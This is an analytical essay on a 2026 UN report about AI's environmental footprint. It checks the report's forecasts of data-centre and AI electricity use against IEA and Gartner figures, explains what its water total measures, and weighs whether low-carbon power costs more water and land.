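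The industry representatives in the same story did not challenge the figures. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, said operators were committed to growing "responsibly, transparently". Caleb Max, president of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, pointed to rising efficiency and said AI's benefits more than justify its energy use.

Some developers have already yielded to opposition over water cooling. Aaron Bilyeu of the developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure said that the public no longer accepts data centres consuming water for cooling, according to Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* (2026). Operators had preferred water because it is cheaper and uses less energy, so giving it up will raise the footprint the authors measured. It will also test Shah's prediction that local opposition will continue anyway.

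### The questions in dispute

- **How much electricity will AI use?** The authors project 378 TWh in 2030. Most critics accept the scale, but Valencia stresses the assumptions behind it and Knott expects companies to push for more.
- **What does the water total measure?** Aczel and colleagues count the water behind each kilowatt-hour. Scrimgeour calls this double counting where the power comes from dams, and the German hydrologists want consumption kept separate.
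- **Does low-carbon electricity cost more water and land?** The authors say that it can. Kappel thinks they reach this view by neglecting solar power and the land that fossil fuels use.
- **Will efficiency reduce the total?** The authors doubt it, and Knott's argument about growth gives a further reason for doubt. The industry presents efficiency as part of the answer.
- **Who bears the costs?** The authors point to communities near data centres and mines. Masley replies that American counties gain large tax revenues for little water, while Shah says residents are defending more than their water.
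- **What should governments do?** The authors want disclosure, energy budgets and better planning. Scrimgeour would rely on ordinary water law, and Gröger and Knott want limits on the companies' power.

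## How much electricity AI will use, and where the 3% comes from

The report's most widely repeated figure is that data centres could use "almost 3%" of the world's electricity in 2030 for all their work, including AI. For AI alone, Aczel and colleagues project 378 TWh, a little over 1% of the world's electricity. Newer forecasts suggest that their projection for data centres was about right but their projection for AI was too low.

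### How a figure for data centres became a figure for AI

The 945 TWh behind the 3% comes from the International Energy Agency. In its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA projected that all data centres together would use this much in 2030, and put it at just under 3% of global electricity consumption. The agency has since forecast that the world will use 33,600 TWh in 2030, up from 28,200 TWh in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The percentage still holds:

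945 ÷ 33,600 = 2.8%

Aczel and colleagues estimate AI's electricity use by multiplying the 945 TWh for data centres by 40%, the share that "some projections suggest" AI will reach by then. The result, 378 TWh, is 1.1% of the same world total, or 1.2% if calculated as 40% of a rounded 3%. AI used 93 TWh in 2025, about a third of 1%.

Media coverage confused the two figures within a day. On 4 June The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, ran an article by Turnbull-McRae (2026), *UN report warns AI could soon use 3% of world's electricity*. She wrote that AI's energy use "could double to consume 3% of the world's electricity". In the report, electricity use roughly doubles for all data centres and quadruples for AI, so her 3% is the figure for all data centres. She correctly attributes the 9.3 trillion litres of water to data centres. Live Science reprinted the article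 three days later under a new headline with the same mistake.

In August, ABC Color's *La energía será el gran destino de la inversión* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, also reported that the International Energy Agency expected AI to account for 3% of global demand.

The mistake makes AI's projected electricity use about two and a half times too large. If AI alone used 3% of the world's electricity and still made up 40% of data centres' use, data centres would need about 2,500 TWh in 2030, roughly twice the highest forecast discussed below.

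### Two forecasters in one trend

In November 2025 the business research company Gartner estimated that data centres would use 448 TWh that year, 93 TWh of it in servers built for AI. In the report, Aczel and colleagues give the same figures for 2025 but take their 2030 total from the IEA.

Combining the two is a problem because the forecasters disagree about 2025. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh that year, 37 TWh more than Gartner's estimate. The IEA published its figure in April 2026, two months before the UN report.

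Combining the two forecasts also changes the apparent growth rate. Aczel and colleagues cite the IEA's estimate of 415 TWh for 2024, so their figures imply growth of 8% in 2025 and then about 16% a year until 2030. Neither forecast has such an acceleration. Gartner's November forecast had growth of 16% in 2025 and about 17% a year after that, and the IEA's 2025 report had an average of around 15% a year from 2024 to 2030. The IEA has since found that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and its April 2026 projection of 950 TWh for 2030 implies slightly slower growth after that, at 14% a year. The combined series also makes the increase from 2025 to 2030 larger, at 497 TWh compared with 465 TWh on the IEA's figures alone.

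These differences are modest, but they matter more for AI, where the starting and end figures measure different things. The 93 TWh covers only the electricity that AI servers draw, not the cooling and other equipment that keep them running, while the 378 TWh is a share of all the electricity data centres use. Gartner (2025) forecast that data centres would use 980 TWh in 2030, of which AI servers would use 432 TWh, or 44%. Using Gartner's forecasts throughout would have made the report's figure for AI about 14% higher.

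### Counting machines

Nobody has measured the electricity use of all the world's data centres, so forecasters estimate it from the equipment. The IEA says the main input to its model is the industry's near-term projections of server shipments, which it adjusts for demand and shortages. Forecasters then estimate how much power each server can draw, how heavily it is used on average, and how much electricity goes on cooling and other overheads.

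A million AI servers that can each draw 10 kilowatts would use 53 TWh a year if they ran around the clock at an average of 60% of their maximum. Overheads of 30% would bring the total to 68 TWh. At an average load of 80%, the total would be 91 TWh. Outsiders can roughly estimate the number of servers from manufacturers' sales, but the operators know far more about the load.

Forecasts for 2030 also depend on how quickly companies are assumed to add machines, and small differences in that rate compound. Electricity use that starts at 450 TWh reaches about 870 TWh after five years if it grows 14% a year, and about 1,120 TWh if it grows 20% a year.

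The agency deals with this uncertainty through scenarios. Its 2025 report gives the following range for 2035:

- In the **Lift-Off** case, people take up AI faster and companies can build more quickly. Data centres use over 1,700 TWh, about 4.4% of the world's electricity. This is around 45% above the agency's main projection, which must therefore be a little under 1,200 TWh.
- In the **High Efficiency** case, better hardware and software do the same work with over 15% less electricity, for a total of about 970 TWh.
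- In the **Headwinds** case, slow adoption and supply problems hold data centres to about 700 TWh, less than 2% of the world's electricity.

The top of the range is almost two and a half times the bottom. The UN report gives a single figure of 945 TWh for 2030, which doesn't show this uncertainty, although the uncertainty should be smaller because 2030 is closer.

Gartner's newer forecast is well above the agency's. One week after the UN report appeared, Gartner (2026) predicted that data centres would use 565 TWh in 2026, 702 TWh in 2027 and over 1,200 TWh in 2030. It had raised its 2030 figure by more than a fifth in seven months. Its estimate for 2025 had moved by only 1 TWh, so the increase comes from faster expected growth.

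The property company JLL is more cautious, expecting the world's data centre capacity to grow from 103 gigawatts to 200 gigawatts by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*. Gartner expects 290 gigawatts. Capacity is the most power that data centres can draw at one moment, so it has to be converted for comparison with terawatt-hours. Gartner's figures for 2025, 104 gigawatts and 447 TWh, imply that data centres draw a little under half of their maximum on average. At that rate, JLL's 200 gigawatts would use roughly 860 TWh a year. This estimate is approximate because the two companies may define capacity differently.

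### The forecast since June

In November 2026, the agency raised its projection of data centres' electricity use to roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030, in the Stated Policies Scenario of its annual *World Energy Outlook* (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). That is 6% more than the 945 TWh in the UN report, a small gap given the range of the forecasts. This suggests the report's total is slightly low, and it would be much too low only if Gartner's forecast were right.

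The 3% figure also still holds, because the world's total consumption is growing as well. A thousand terawatt-hours (TWh) would be 3.0% of 33,600 TWh. The total may be even larger by then. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* raises the estimate for 2025 to 28,600 TWh and projects 30,700 TWh for 2027.

Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency expects emissions to rise 70% while electricity use doubles, so each kilowatt-hour would produce about 15% less carbon dioxide than today. Aczel and colleagues held carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour constant, so a slightly low electricity total does not make their carbon total too low.

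### How much of it is AI

AI's share is harder to establish, and here the report looks further off. The agency counts AI-focused data centres, which are sites designed for AI, rather than AI servers. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides that an IEA analyst presented in June, shows these sites tripling their electricity use between 2025 and 2030 while conventional data centres grow by 40%. Since the agency's totals for the two years were 485 and 950 TWh, the amount for AI sites in 2025, *A*, follows from a simple equation:

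3*A* + 1.4 × (485 − *A*) = 950

This gives about 170 TWh for AI sites in 2025 and 510 TWh in 2030, or a little over half of all data-centre electricity. The growth rates in the slides are rounded, so the 2030 figure could easily be 30 TWh higher or lower.

On these numbers, AI sites account for 73% of the growth to 2030. The share in the November outlook is similar, at about three quarters, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Three quarters of the rise from 485 to 1,000 TWh is about 385 TWh, which is more than the 378 TWh that Aczel and colleagues project for AI in total. Adding the 170 TWh that AI sites used in 2025 brings the total to about 555 TWh. Even with the report's own starting point of 93 TWh, the total would be about 480 TWh.

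Gartner's figures also give a higher total for AI than the report does when AI's share of cooling is included. The June forecast divides the 447 TWh for 2025 into 193 TWh for conventional servers, 95 TWh for AI servers and 159 TWh for cooling and other infrastructure. If that 159 TWh is split between the two kinds of server in proportion to the electricity each uses, AI's total for 2025 is about 147 TWh, over 50% more than the report's 93 TWh. The same calculation gives about 395 TWh for 2027, which is more than the report's figure for 2030.

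| Forecast | All data centres, 2025 (TWh) | All data centres, 2030 (TWh) | AI, 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | 415 (for 2024) | 945 | no total given |
| Gartner, November 2025 | 448 | 980 | 432 (servers only) |
| IEA, April 2026 | 485 | 950 | about 510 (AI sites, calculated above) |
| Aczel and colleagues, June 2026 | 448 | 945 | 378 (40% of the total) |
| Gartner, June 2026 | 447 | over 1,200 | no total given |
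| IEA, November 2026 | not restated | about 1,000 | about 555 (AI sites, calculated above) |

None of these definitions quite matches what people mean by AI's electricity use. An AI-focused site may do some other work, ordinary data centres run some AI, and a figure for servers alone leaves out cooling. But the newer evidence suggests 480 to 555 TWh in 2030, which would make the report's 378 TWh between a fifth and a third too low. The report's carbon, water and land totals for AI are its electricity figure multiplied by fixed averages, so they would rise in proportion, by between a quarter and a half.

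The 3% headline would still be wrong, because at 555 TWh AI would use about 1.7% of the world's electricity. To reach 3% in 2030, it would need about 1,000 TWh, as much as the agency now expects all data centres to use.

### What could hold growth back

Technology companies are spending enough to justify much higher forecasts. According to the IEA, the largest invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and will probably invest 75% more in 2026, and AI-focused sites tripled their capacity in 18 months. But in April 2026 the agency raised its projection for 2030 by only 5 TWh, because it doubts that suppliers and grids can keep up. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, says the only significant revision was a cut to the near-term Lift-Off case, for the same reason.

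Grid connections are one obstacle. A company can have a data centre running in two or three years, but new power lines and power stations usually take longer. In some of the industry's main growth markets, planned data centres would together need more power than the market's current peak demand. This finding is from the November outlook, as reported by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 in *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) ("IEA: surge in data-centre investment may overwhelm the world's grids"). Not all of these projects will go ahead, and some developers apply for more power than they will use at first.

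*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the outlook also counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. They would use 438 TWh a year at full power, and about half that at the average load implied by Gartner's figures.

Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas-fired power stations on site. They have proposed or begun developing 47 gigawatts of these, according to Kauf, but satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the projects. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Operators without grid backup have to build 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs, and gas turbines are in short supply after orders rose by 70% in 2025.

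Transformers, which convert electricity to a voltage a site can use, are also scarce. High-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI processors with data quickly, is scarce too, and the IEA expects that shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Chip makers also have limited capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit.

These shortages limit how many machines companies can install, however much money they have. They also make Gartner's figure of over 1,200 TWh harder to interpret. Gartner says that power supply is already limiting AI capacity and that grids will not meet the needs of future construction. If so, part of the forecast demand may never turn into electricity use. The agency accounts for such limits more explicitly in its central projection, and growth in 2025 was in line with its expectations, though one year is a weak test of the projection.

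Demand could fall short too. Investment has become too large for companies to fund from their own resources, so growth depends on investors continuing to expect a return. Kauf points out that today's data centre electricity could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. The projected growth therefore also depends on new uses such as AI agents, which need far more energy per task. The Headwinds case becomes more likely if those uses disappoint, but the agency sees room for much higher consumption after 2030 if they spread and suppliers catch up.

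### What data would settle it

The forecasters' figures for 2025 differ by 37 TWh, which is 40% of the report's figure for AI that year. Because 2025 has already ended, better projections alone will not resolve the dispute. The most useful data would be metered electricity from each large data centre, with AI servers and their share of the cooling listed separately. Operators would also need to publish how heavily they use their machines, since the number of chips is a poor guide to the load. The IEA has asked technology companies for more systematic disclosure, and notes that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often or how intensively people use AI.

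Even without that detail, annual totals should soon show which forecast is closer. If data centres' electricity use grows steadily to 1,000 TWh in 2030, it will be about a third higher in 2027 than the agency's figure for 2025. Gartner expects a rise of 57% over the same two years. The forecasters disagree about the starting level, but their growth rates can still be compared as long as each keeps counting the same buildings.

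## What the water figure measures

The report's best-known water figure, 9.3 trillion litres, covers the water used to generate the 945 TWh of electricity that data centres could use in 2030. Aczel and colleagues leave out on-site cooling. The largest parts of the total appear to be evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams and the water taken up by plants that power stations later burn. Cooling water at power stations probably makes up less than half. A smaller data centre industry would therefore free much less water than readers might expect from the total.

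### How it became cooling water

The body of the report gives 9.32 trillion litres as the water footprint of "producing the required electricity". The confusion seems to have come from a looser phrase elsewhere, "electricity production and cooling", which others reworded. The press release that UNRIC reproduces puts cooling first ("from cooling and power generation"), as does the UN News story on the UN's website for India ("for cooling and energy production"). The Science Media Centre's summary left out power generation.

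A list of key numbers near the end of the press release correctly describes the 9.3 trillion litres as the footprint of data centres' electricity. But a journalist reading from the top will see the looser phrase first.

Other outlets also described the figure unclearly. Reuters wrote that data centres "consumed 4.5 trillion litres of water" in 2025, which sounds as if the water was used in the buildings. An article on the environmental news site Earth.org, *9.3 trillion liters of water*, called the total for all data centres "AI-related water consumption". Borenstein (2026) correctly wrote in the Associated Press article *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers* that producing the electricity consumed the water.

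The mistake points to the wrong remedy, because the 9.3 trillion litre figure would not fall even if operators stopped using cooling water altogether.

### What makes up the 9.9 litres

The UN report's world average is 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, with no breakdown by energy source. The best available guide to the breakdown is Mekonnen, Gerbens-Leenes and Hoekstra (2015), a study from the University of Twente in the Netherlands. It estimated how much water the world consumes in making electricity and heat, from mining the fuel to running the plant. Madani's group seems to have relied on this study. Its ranges for coal and hydropower, converted to litres per kilowatt-hour, are identical to those in the group's 2019 paper on European electricity, which the UN report cites for its averages.

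The table shows the Twente results for 2008 to 2012. The values for coal, nuclear, gas and solar panels are calculated from the study's medians.

| Source | Share of electricity and heat | Litres per kWh | Share of water | Where most of the water goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | 14% | 54 | 49% | Evaporation from reservoirs |
| Firewood | 1% | 560 | 43% | Growing the trees |
| Coal and lignite | 41% | 1.9 | 5% | Cooling the plant |
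| Nuclear | 11% | 2.4 | 2% | Cooling the plant |
| Natural gas | 26% | 1.0 | 2% | Cooling the plant |
| Solar panels | 0.1% | 0.4 | under 0.1% | Making the panels |
| Wind | 1% | 0.005 | under 0.1% | Making the turbines |

Coal and nuclear plants, and many gas plants, use steam to drive a turbine and then have to condense it. Many do this by evaporating other water in a cooling tower. The amount of water consumed depends on the equipment. Mytton's *Data centre water consumption* gives at most 0.02 litres per kilowatt-hour for an efficient gas plant with air cooling, and 0.53 litres for one kind of coal plant, which withdraws 132.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Wind turbines and solar panels have no steam to condense.

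The firewood figure is so large because Mekonnen and colleagues counted the water that a forest gives off while the trees grow, and divided it by the wood harvested. Nearly all of that water is rain. It counts as consumption because it never reaches a river, but nobody pumped it. The researchers left out energy crops and organic waste. An irrigated energy crop would concern other water users more, because the farmer takes some of its water from a river or aquifer.

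The Twente average for all sources is 15.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, about one and a half times the UN report's 9.9, so the two figures cannot be based on exactly the same values. The Twente data still allow a rough breakdown of the UN figure. The sources in the study other than hydropower and firewood average about 1.6 litres. They supply around 84% of the world's electricity, so they would contribute about 1.3 litres to the world average. Hydropower and bioenergy would account for the other 8.6 litres, or 87%. If the other sources used twice as much water, hydropower and bioenergy would still make up nearly three quarters of the total.

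The split of the 8.6 litres between hydropower and bioenergy is less certain. Bioenergy supplies roughly 2% of the world's electricity. At 72 litres per kilowatt-hour, the lowest value in the 2019 paper, bioenergy would contribute 1.4 litres and leave 7.2 for hydropower. That is 50 litres per kilowatt-hour of hydropower, close to the Twente figure of 54. At the highest value, 230 litres, bioenergy would contribute 4.6 litres and leave 4.0 for hydropower.

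On these assumptions, reservoir evaporation makes up 3.8 to 6.8 trillion of the 9.3 trillion litres. Everything except hydropower and bioenergy comes to about 1.2 trillion litres, most of it for cooling at coal, gas and nuclear plants.

The match with the Twente study also helps to answer the German hydrologists who could not tell whether the total was withdrawal or consumption. Mekonnen and colleagues counted only consumption. *The Water Footprint of Data Centers*, another paper the UN report cites for its averages, also counted mostly consumption. So the 9.3 trillion litres is very probably consumption, though the report's authors should have said so.

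### The water behind a dam

For hydropower, the footprint counts the water that evaporates from the reservoir and excludes the water that passes through the turbines. Scrimgeour objects that counting hydropower's water counts the same impact twice, because a dam's water continues downstream whoever buys the electricity, but that is true only of the water the footprint excludes.

In *The blue water footprint of electricity from hydropower*, Mekonnen and Hoekstra (2012) examined whether hydropower consumes river water or only uses it in the river. They estimated that 90 trillion litres a year evaporate from the reservoirs at 35 sites, equivalent to a tenth of the river water and groundwater that the world's crops consumed in 2000. The UN report's water total for all data centres in 2030 is about a tenth of what those 35 sites lose each year.

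So dams do consume water, and "double counting" isn't quite the right name for the problem. The difficulty is in connecting the evaporation to a customer. Analysts calculate the footprint of hydropower like this:

litres per kilowatt-hour = share assigned to electricity × yearly evaporation ÷ electricity generated

Suppose that a reservoir covers 100 square kilometres and loses a metre of depth, or 100 billion litres, to evaporation each year. If its power station generates one terawatt-hour a year and the analyst assigns all of the evaporation to electricity, each kilowatt-hour has a footprint of 100 litres. A data centre that buys a tenth of the output has a footprint of 10 billion litres. If the data centre closes, its footprint falls to zero, but the reservoir still loses about 100 billion litres a year, because evaporation depends on the lake's surface and the weather. In a drought the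 station might generate only half as much, and the footprint of each kilowatt-hour would rise towards 200 litres even if customers changed nothing.

Scrimgeour is therefore mostly right about a data centre's effect on an existing dam, but his reason is incomplete. An average footprint divides up water already lost and doesn't show how much water one more customer uses.

The share of evaporation assigned to electricity is also a choice. Many reservoirs supply irrigation or towns, or hold back floods, as well as generating power. Mekonnen and colleagues assigned all of the evaporation to electricity where power was the dam's main purpose, half where it came second and a third where it came third. In the example above, the footprint of the same dam would be 100, 50 or 33 litres per kilowatt-hour. The rule is reasonable for a global estimate of one industry. But if analysts of irrigation and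 flood control also used it, the shares for a dam with all three purposes would add up to 183% of its evaporation, which would be double counting.

Researchers also disagree on how much of the evaporation to count. The valley lost water through its soil and plants before it was flooded, and subtracting that loss would lower the footprint. But Mekonnen and colleagues warn that their data miss many small reservoirs, so their estimate could be too low. The 35 sites in the 2012 study average about 245 litres per kilowatt-hour, more than four times the 2015 figure for hydropower worldwide. With so much room for judgement, I expect careful analysts to reach quite different totals for the same data centres.

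Extra demand does consume extra water in some cases. A power station with cooling towers evaporates more water when it generates more electricity, including when it replaces hydropower that a data centre has bought. If a utility builds a dam to supply data centres, it is fair to assign the evaporation from the new reservoir to them. The same goes for the water used by newly planted energy crops, especially irrigated ones.

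Average and extra water use can differ greatly. The report projects that data centres will use 497 TWh more electricity in 2030 than in 2025, and that their water footprint will rise by 4.8 trillion litres. At the Twente medians, gas plants would consume about 0.5 trillion litres to generate that much electricity, coal plants about 0.9 trillion and nuclear plants about 1.2 trillion. Wind and solar would consume much less. Unless the growth leads to new reservoirs or energy crops, the additional consumption is therefore likely to be at most a quarter of the report's increase.

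### Why other estimates differ

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, which could rise to 1,200 billion in 2030, according to Pinheiro Privette's *AI and Water*. The 2030 figure is about an eighth of the UN report's total for that year, even though the agency includes water that Aczel and colleagues leave out. About two thirds of the agency's figure comes from power supply, a quarter from on-site cooling and 8% from making chips.

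If those proportions hold in 2030, the agency's figure for electricity alone would be around 800 billion litres, or 0.85 litres per kilowatt-hour. An average that low can include little of the water used by reservoirs or forests. Without hydropower and bioenergy, the UN report's total would be about 1,200 billion litres, fairly close to the agency's figure. The two estimates probably differ mostly because they count different things, and much less because of any disagreement about how power stations work.

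The agency also estimates that data centres already withdraw over 9 trillion litres of water a year. The UN report's figure of 9.3 trillion is for 2030 and almost certainly measures consumption, so the similarity is a coincidence.

*The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) estimates the water footprint of AI alone at 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres in 2025. The UN report's figure is over 900 billion. The two sources are much closer on carbon, where the UN report's 40 million tonnes falls within de Vries-Gao's range of 32.6 to 79.7 million. Both ends of de Vries-Gao's range imply 9.6 litres of water per kilogram of carbon dioxide, while the UN report's averages imply about 23. The estimates therefore differ mainly in the amount of water counted per unit of electricity.

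Because that ratio is constant, his range reflects uncertainty about the size of AI but not about its water intensity, so the true uncertainty must be wider. De Vries-Gao stresses how little data is available. Operators' environmental reports do not separate AI from other computing, and often lack the figures needed to calculate a total for the company's data centres. Many operators may not know how much water they use. In a 2021 survey that Pinheiro Privette cites, only 51% of operators tracked their water use at all, and 10% did so across all their sites.

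Some estimates are higher than the UN report's. A British government blog post, *AI's thirst for water* (2025), repeats a prediction that AI will raise global water usage from 1.1 to 6.6 billion cubic metres by 2027. That is 6.6 trillion litres, well above the 3.7 trillion that Aczel and colleagues project for AI in 2030. "Usage" could mean withdrawal or consumption, and if it means withdrawal, the two numbers aren't comparable.

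Pinheiro Privette's article puts the water consumption of American data centres in 2018 at 513 billion litres, nearly as much as the agency's current figure for the entire world. Both figures can be right only if they count different things, which makes the risk of mixing sources even clearer.

On-site water would add fairly little to the UN report's total. Operators measure it in litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity delivered to the computing equipment, a ratio called water usage effectiveness. *A Review of Thermal Management in Modern Data Centres* (2026) collects 83 reported values. Sites that cool their servers with a sealed liquid loop and release the heat through dry coolers use almost no water, while evaporative systems use up to 2.5 litres. Of the 83 values, 23 exceed 0.4 litres, an industry pact's target for new data centres. Pinheiro Privette gives an average of 1.8 litres.

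If three quarters of the 945 TWh reached computing equipment, on-site water use would be about 0.3 trillion litres at the pact's target and 1.3 trillion at the 1.8-litre average. Including it would raise the 9.3 trillion by 3 to 14%. The same water would be much larger relative to the agency's smaller total.

### Twenty litres a day

The comparison with Sub-Saharan Africa assumes that a person needs 20 litres a day for basic domestic use, or 7,300 litres a year:

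9.32 trillion ÷ 7,300 = 1.28 billion people

The arithmetic is correct, but 20 litres per person a day is a very low allowance. At 50 litres, the same water would supply only about 510 million people.

A bigger problem is that the comparison counts different kinds of water use. The 20 litres covers only what people use at home for drinking, cooking and washing, and leaves out the water used to produce their food and electricity, while the data centres' figure consists entirely of water used to produce electricity. In the Twente study, electricity in Africa has an average water footprint of about 82 litres per kilowatt-hour, because so much of it comes from dams in hot places. At the UN report's figure of 130 kilowatt-hours per person a year for homes in Sub-Saharan Africa, an average person's home electricity would have a water footprint of 29 litres a day, more than all of their drinking,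 cooking and washing. Few people would conclude from this that using electricity at home deprives neighbours of water, and the same caution should apply to data centres.

The UN report's total for data centres in 2030 is between 0.2 and 0.3% of the world's annual freshwater withdrawals, and its total for AI is about 0.1%. On-site cooling, at 0.3 trillion litres, would be less than 0.01%. Farming takes 2,500 to 3,100 trillion litres a year, according to Pinheiro Privette, and accounts for about 70% of withdrawals, so the world total would be roughly 3,600 to 4,400 trillion litres. The comparisons with data centres and AI are approximate because they compare consumption with withdrawals and because some of the data centres' water is rain.

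Beef is another useful comparison because the usual figure for its water footprint also includes rain. At 15,000 litres per kilogram, 9.3 trillion litres would produce about 620,000 tonnes of beef, or 75 grams a year for each person on Earth.

The Consumers' Association of Penang's *AI is Threatening Natural Resources for Billions, UN Scientists Warn* quotes Madani as saying that AI "will not simply 'run out'" of water or electricity worldwide, but that badly planned data centres could run into existing shortages in particular places. This local concern is more defensible than the global comparison, but it requires different figures.

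### When a small total matters locally

Google's data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, withdrew 355 million gallons (about 1.3 billion litres) of water in 2021. That is 0.03% of the UN report's global total for 2025, but it was 29% of the city's water demand, according to Pinheiro Privette. Google agreed to spend $28.5 million upgrading the water system.

On-site use has this effect because it all comes from one place. The water used to produce a data centre's electricity is spread over many power stations and river basins, sometimes in other countries. Some of the water used for French nuclear power, for example, is used to mine uranium in Canada and Niger. A cooling system draws on the site's local supply, which for many data centres is the same treated drinking water that households use. About a fifth of American data centres are expected to draw on moderately or highly stressed river basins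 in the west of the country.

Timing can add to the strain on local water supplies. Many data centres use outside air for cooling when the weather is cool, and evaporate water only when it is too warm for that. A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment that averages a modest 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour over the year uses 438 million litres, or 1.2 million a day on average. But if the evaporation all happens on the hottest 100 days, the site takes 4.4 million litres on each of them. Those are often the days when rivers are low and farmers and households also need the most water. The local utility needs enough pipes, pumps and stored water to meet that peak, not just the annual average.

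Permits can also allow a site to take much more water than it uses. Aczel and colleagues report that Google's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, has permission to take 5.5 billion litres a year, which they calculate would meet the basic needs of 753,000 people. A permit is an upper limit, so it is a poor guide to present use, but it shows how much water the city may one day have to provide.

The source of the water matters as much as the amount. Some large operators are switching from drinking water to treated wastewater. Their cooling towers evaporate as much water as before, but no longer take it from the supply that households drink. In a place such as Querétaro, Mexico, where a long drought has shrunk the reservoir, the switch could matter more to residents than a large cut in the global total.

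## Whether low-carbon electricity costs more water and land

Low-carbon electricity can use more or less water and land than coal power, depending on the source. The largest increases come from growing fuel for bioenergy and from water evaporating behind hydroelectric dams. Wind and solar power use less water than coal or gas, and nuclear power takes up very little land. Aczel and colleagues are right that a low carbon footprint doesn't guarantee a low water or land footprint. But their averages are a weak guide to the footprint a new data centre adds, because much of the extra electricity comes from gas plants, solar panels and wind turbines.

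### Comparing countries

The report's best national example is Brazil, where hydropower dominates the grid. Aczel and colleagues estimate that a kilowatt-hour of Brazilian electricity has a carbon footprint 77% below the world average, but a water footprint 191% above average and a land footprint nearly triple the average. The table compares Brazil with seven other countries that have many data centres. Its values are relative to the report's world averages of 422 grams of CO2e, 9.9 litres of water and 153 square centimetres of land per kilowatt-hour. A dash marks a value that the report gives only in a chart.

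| Country | Carbon | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | about 90% below | less than the UK | less than the UK |
| Sweden | about 90% below | 110% above | 2 to 4 times the average |
| Switzerland | 91% below | more than double | – |
| Brazil | 77% below | 191% above | nearly 3 times the average |
| United Kingdom | more than France | more than France | over 4 times the average |
| United States | 18% below | 43–66% below | a fraction of the average |
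| India | 51% above | – | – |
| Indonesia | 62% above | – | – |

Four countries in the report's comparison have more than double the average water footprint: Brazil, Canada, Switzerland and Sweden. All four rely heavily on dams. France's carbon footprint is about as small as Sweden's, but France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain that French electricity has a significantly smaller carbon, water and land footprint than British, Italian or German electricity. By the report's figures, a company that moved a data centre from Frankfurt to Paris would therefore reduce all three footprints of its electricity.

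The United States is below average on all three measures, but its electricity isn't low-carbon. Its carbon footprint of 346 grams per kilowatt-hour is seven to nine times France's.

### Comparing sources

National figures blend several kinds of power station, so comparing individual sources is a better test of the report's claim. The carbon values below are the central ones that Ristic and colleagues used in 2019. The water values come from the Twente study by Mekonnen and colleagues, except for bioenergy, where the range comes from the 2019 paper. The land values are American estimates from *Energy Sprawl Is the Largest Driver of Land Use Change*, which did not involve Madani's group.

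| Source | Carbon (g CO2e per kWh) | Water (litres per kWh) | Land (km² per TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioenergy | 230 | 72–230 | 810 |
| Hydropower | 24 | 54 | 17 |
| Nuclear | 12 | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| Onshore wind | 11 | 0.005 | 1.3 of ground covered, 127 at landscape scale |
| Solar panels | 48 | 0.4 | 15 |
| Natural gas | 490 | 1.0 | 0.2–1.0 of ground covered, 3–8 at landscape scale |
| Coal | 820 | 1.9 | 0.6 for underground mines, 8.2 for surface mines |

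Replacing coal with wind cuts carbon by 99% and eliminates nearly all the water use. Solar panels cut carbon by 94% and water by about four fifths. Nuclear power cuts carbon by 99% and uses about a quarter more water than coal at these values, but the published ranges overlap so much that it may use less. Hydropower cuts carbon by 97% but has 28 times the water footprint of coal.

The table gives some support to Aczel's remark about "how often" low-carbon choices turn out worse for water or land. Across five low-carbon sources, each compared with surface-mined coal on water and on land, the low-carbon source does worse in six of the ten comparisons, or seven if a wind farm's whole area counts. But the differences vary widely. Solar panels take about twice as much land as surface-mined coal, while bioenergy takes about a hundred times as much.

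In the press release that UNRIC reproduces, Aczel also said that judging by carbon alone might lead people to think "renewables make AI infrastructure clean". ScienceBlog's *Renewable-Powered AI Isn’t As Clean As It Looks, According to UN Scientists* bases its argument on this remark and supports it with the figures for bioenergy and Brazil's hydropower. Those figures are little guide to a data centre that runs on wind or solar power, which uses less water than higher-carbon electricity.

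The group's earlier work is also more favorable to low-carbon power than the 2026 report suggests. Ristic and colleagues ranked 11 technologies by cost, carbon, water and land, using five methods of combining the scores. Nuclear, geothermal and onshore wind generally ranked best, and biomass, large hydropower and oil ranked worst. When the researchers left out cost, nuclear came first under all five methods. They cautioned that the rankings depended entirely on their data. Their four criteria did not include accidents or radioactive waste.

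Bioenergy was a bigger part of European energy policy when the group began this research. Ristic and colleagues cite a 2011 forecast that biomass would supply about a fifth of the European Union's renewable electricity in 2020, and over half of its renewable energy once heating and transport were included. Their concern about water and land was reasonable for a programme that relied so heavily on biomass, but it applies less to a grid that is adding mostly solar panels.

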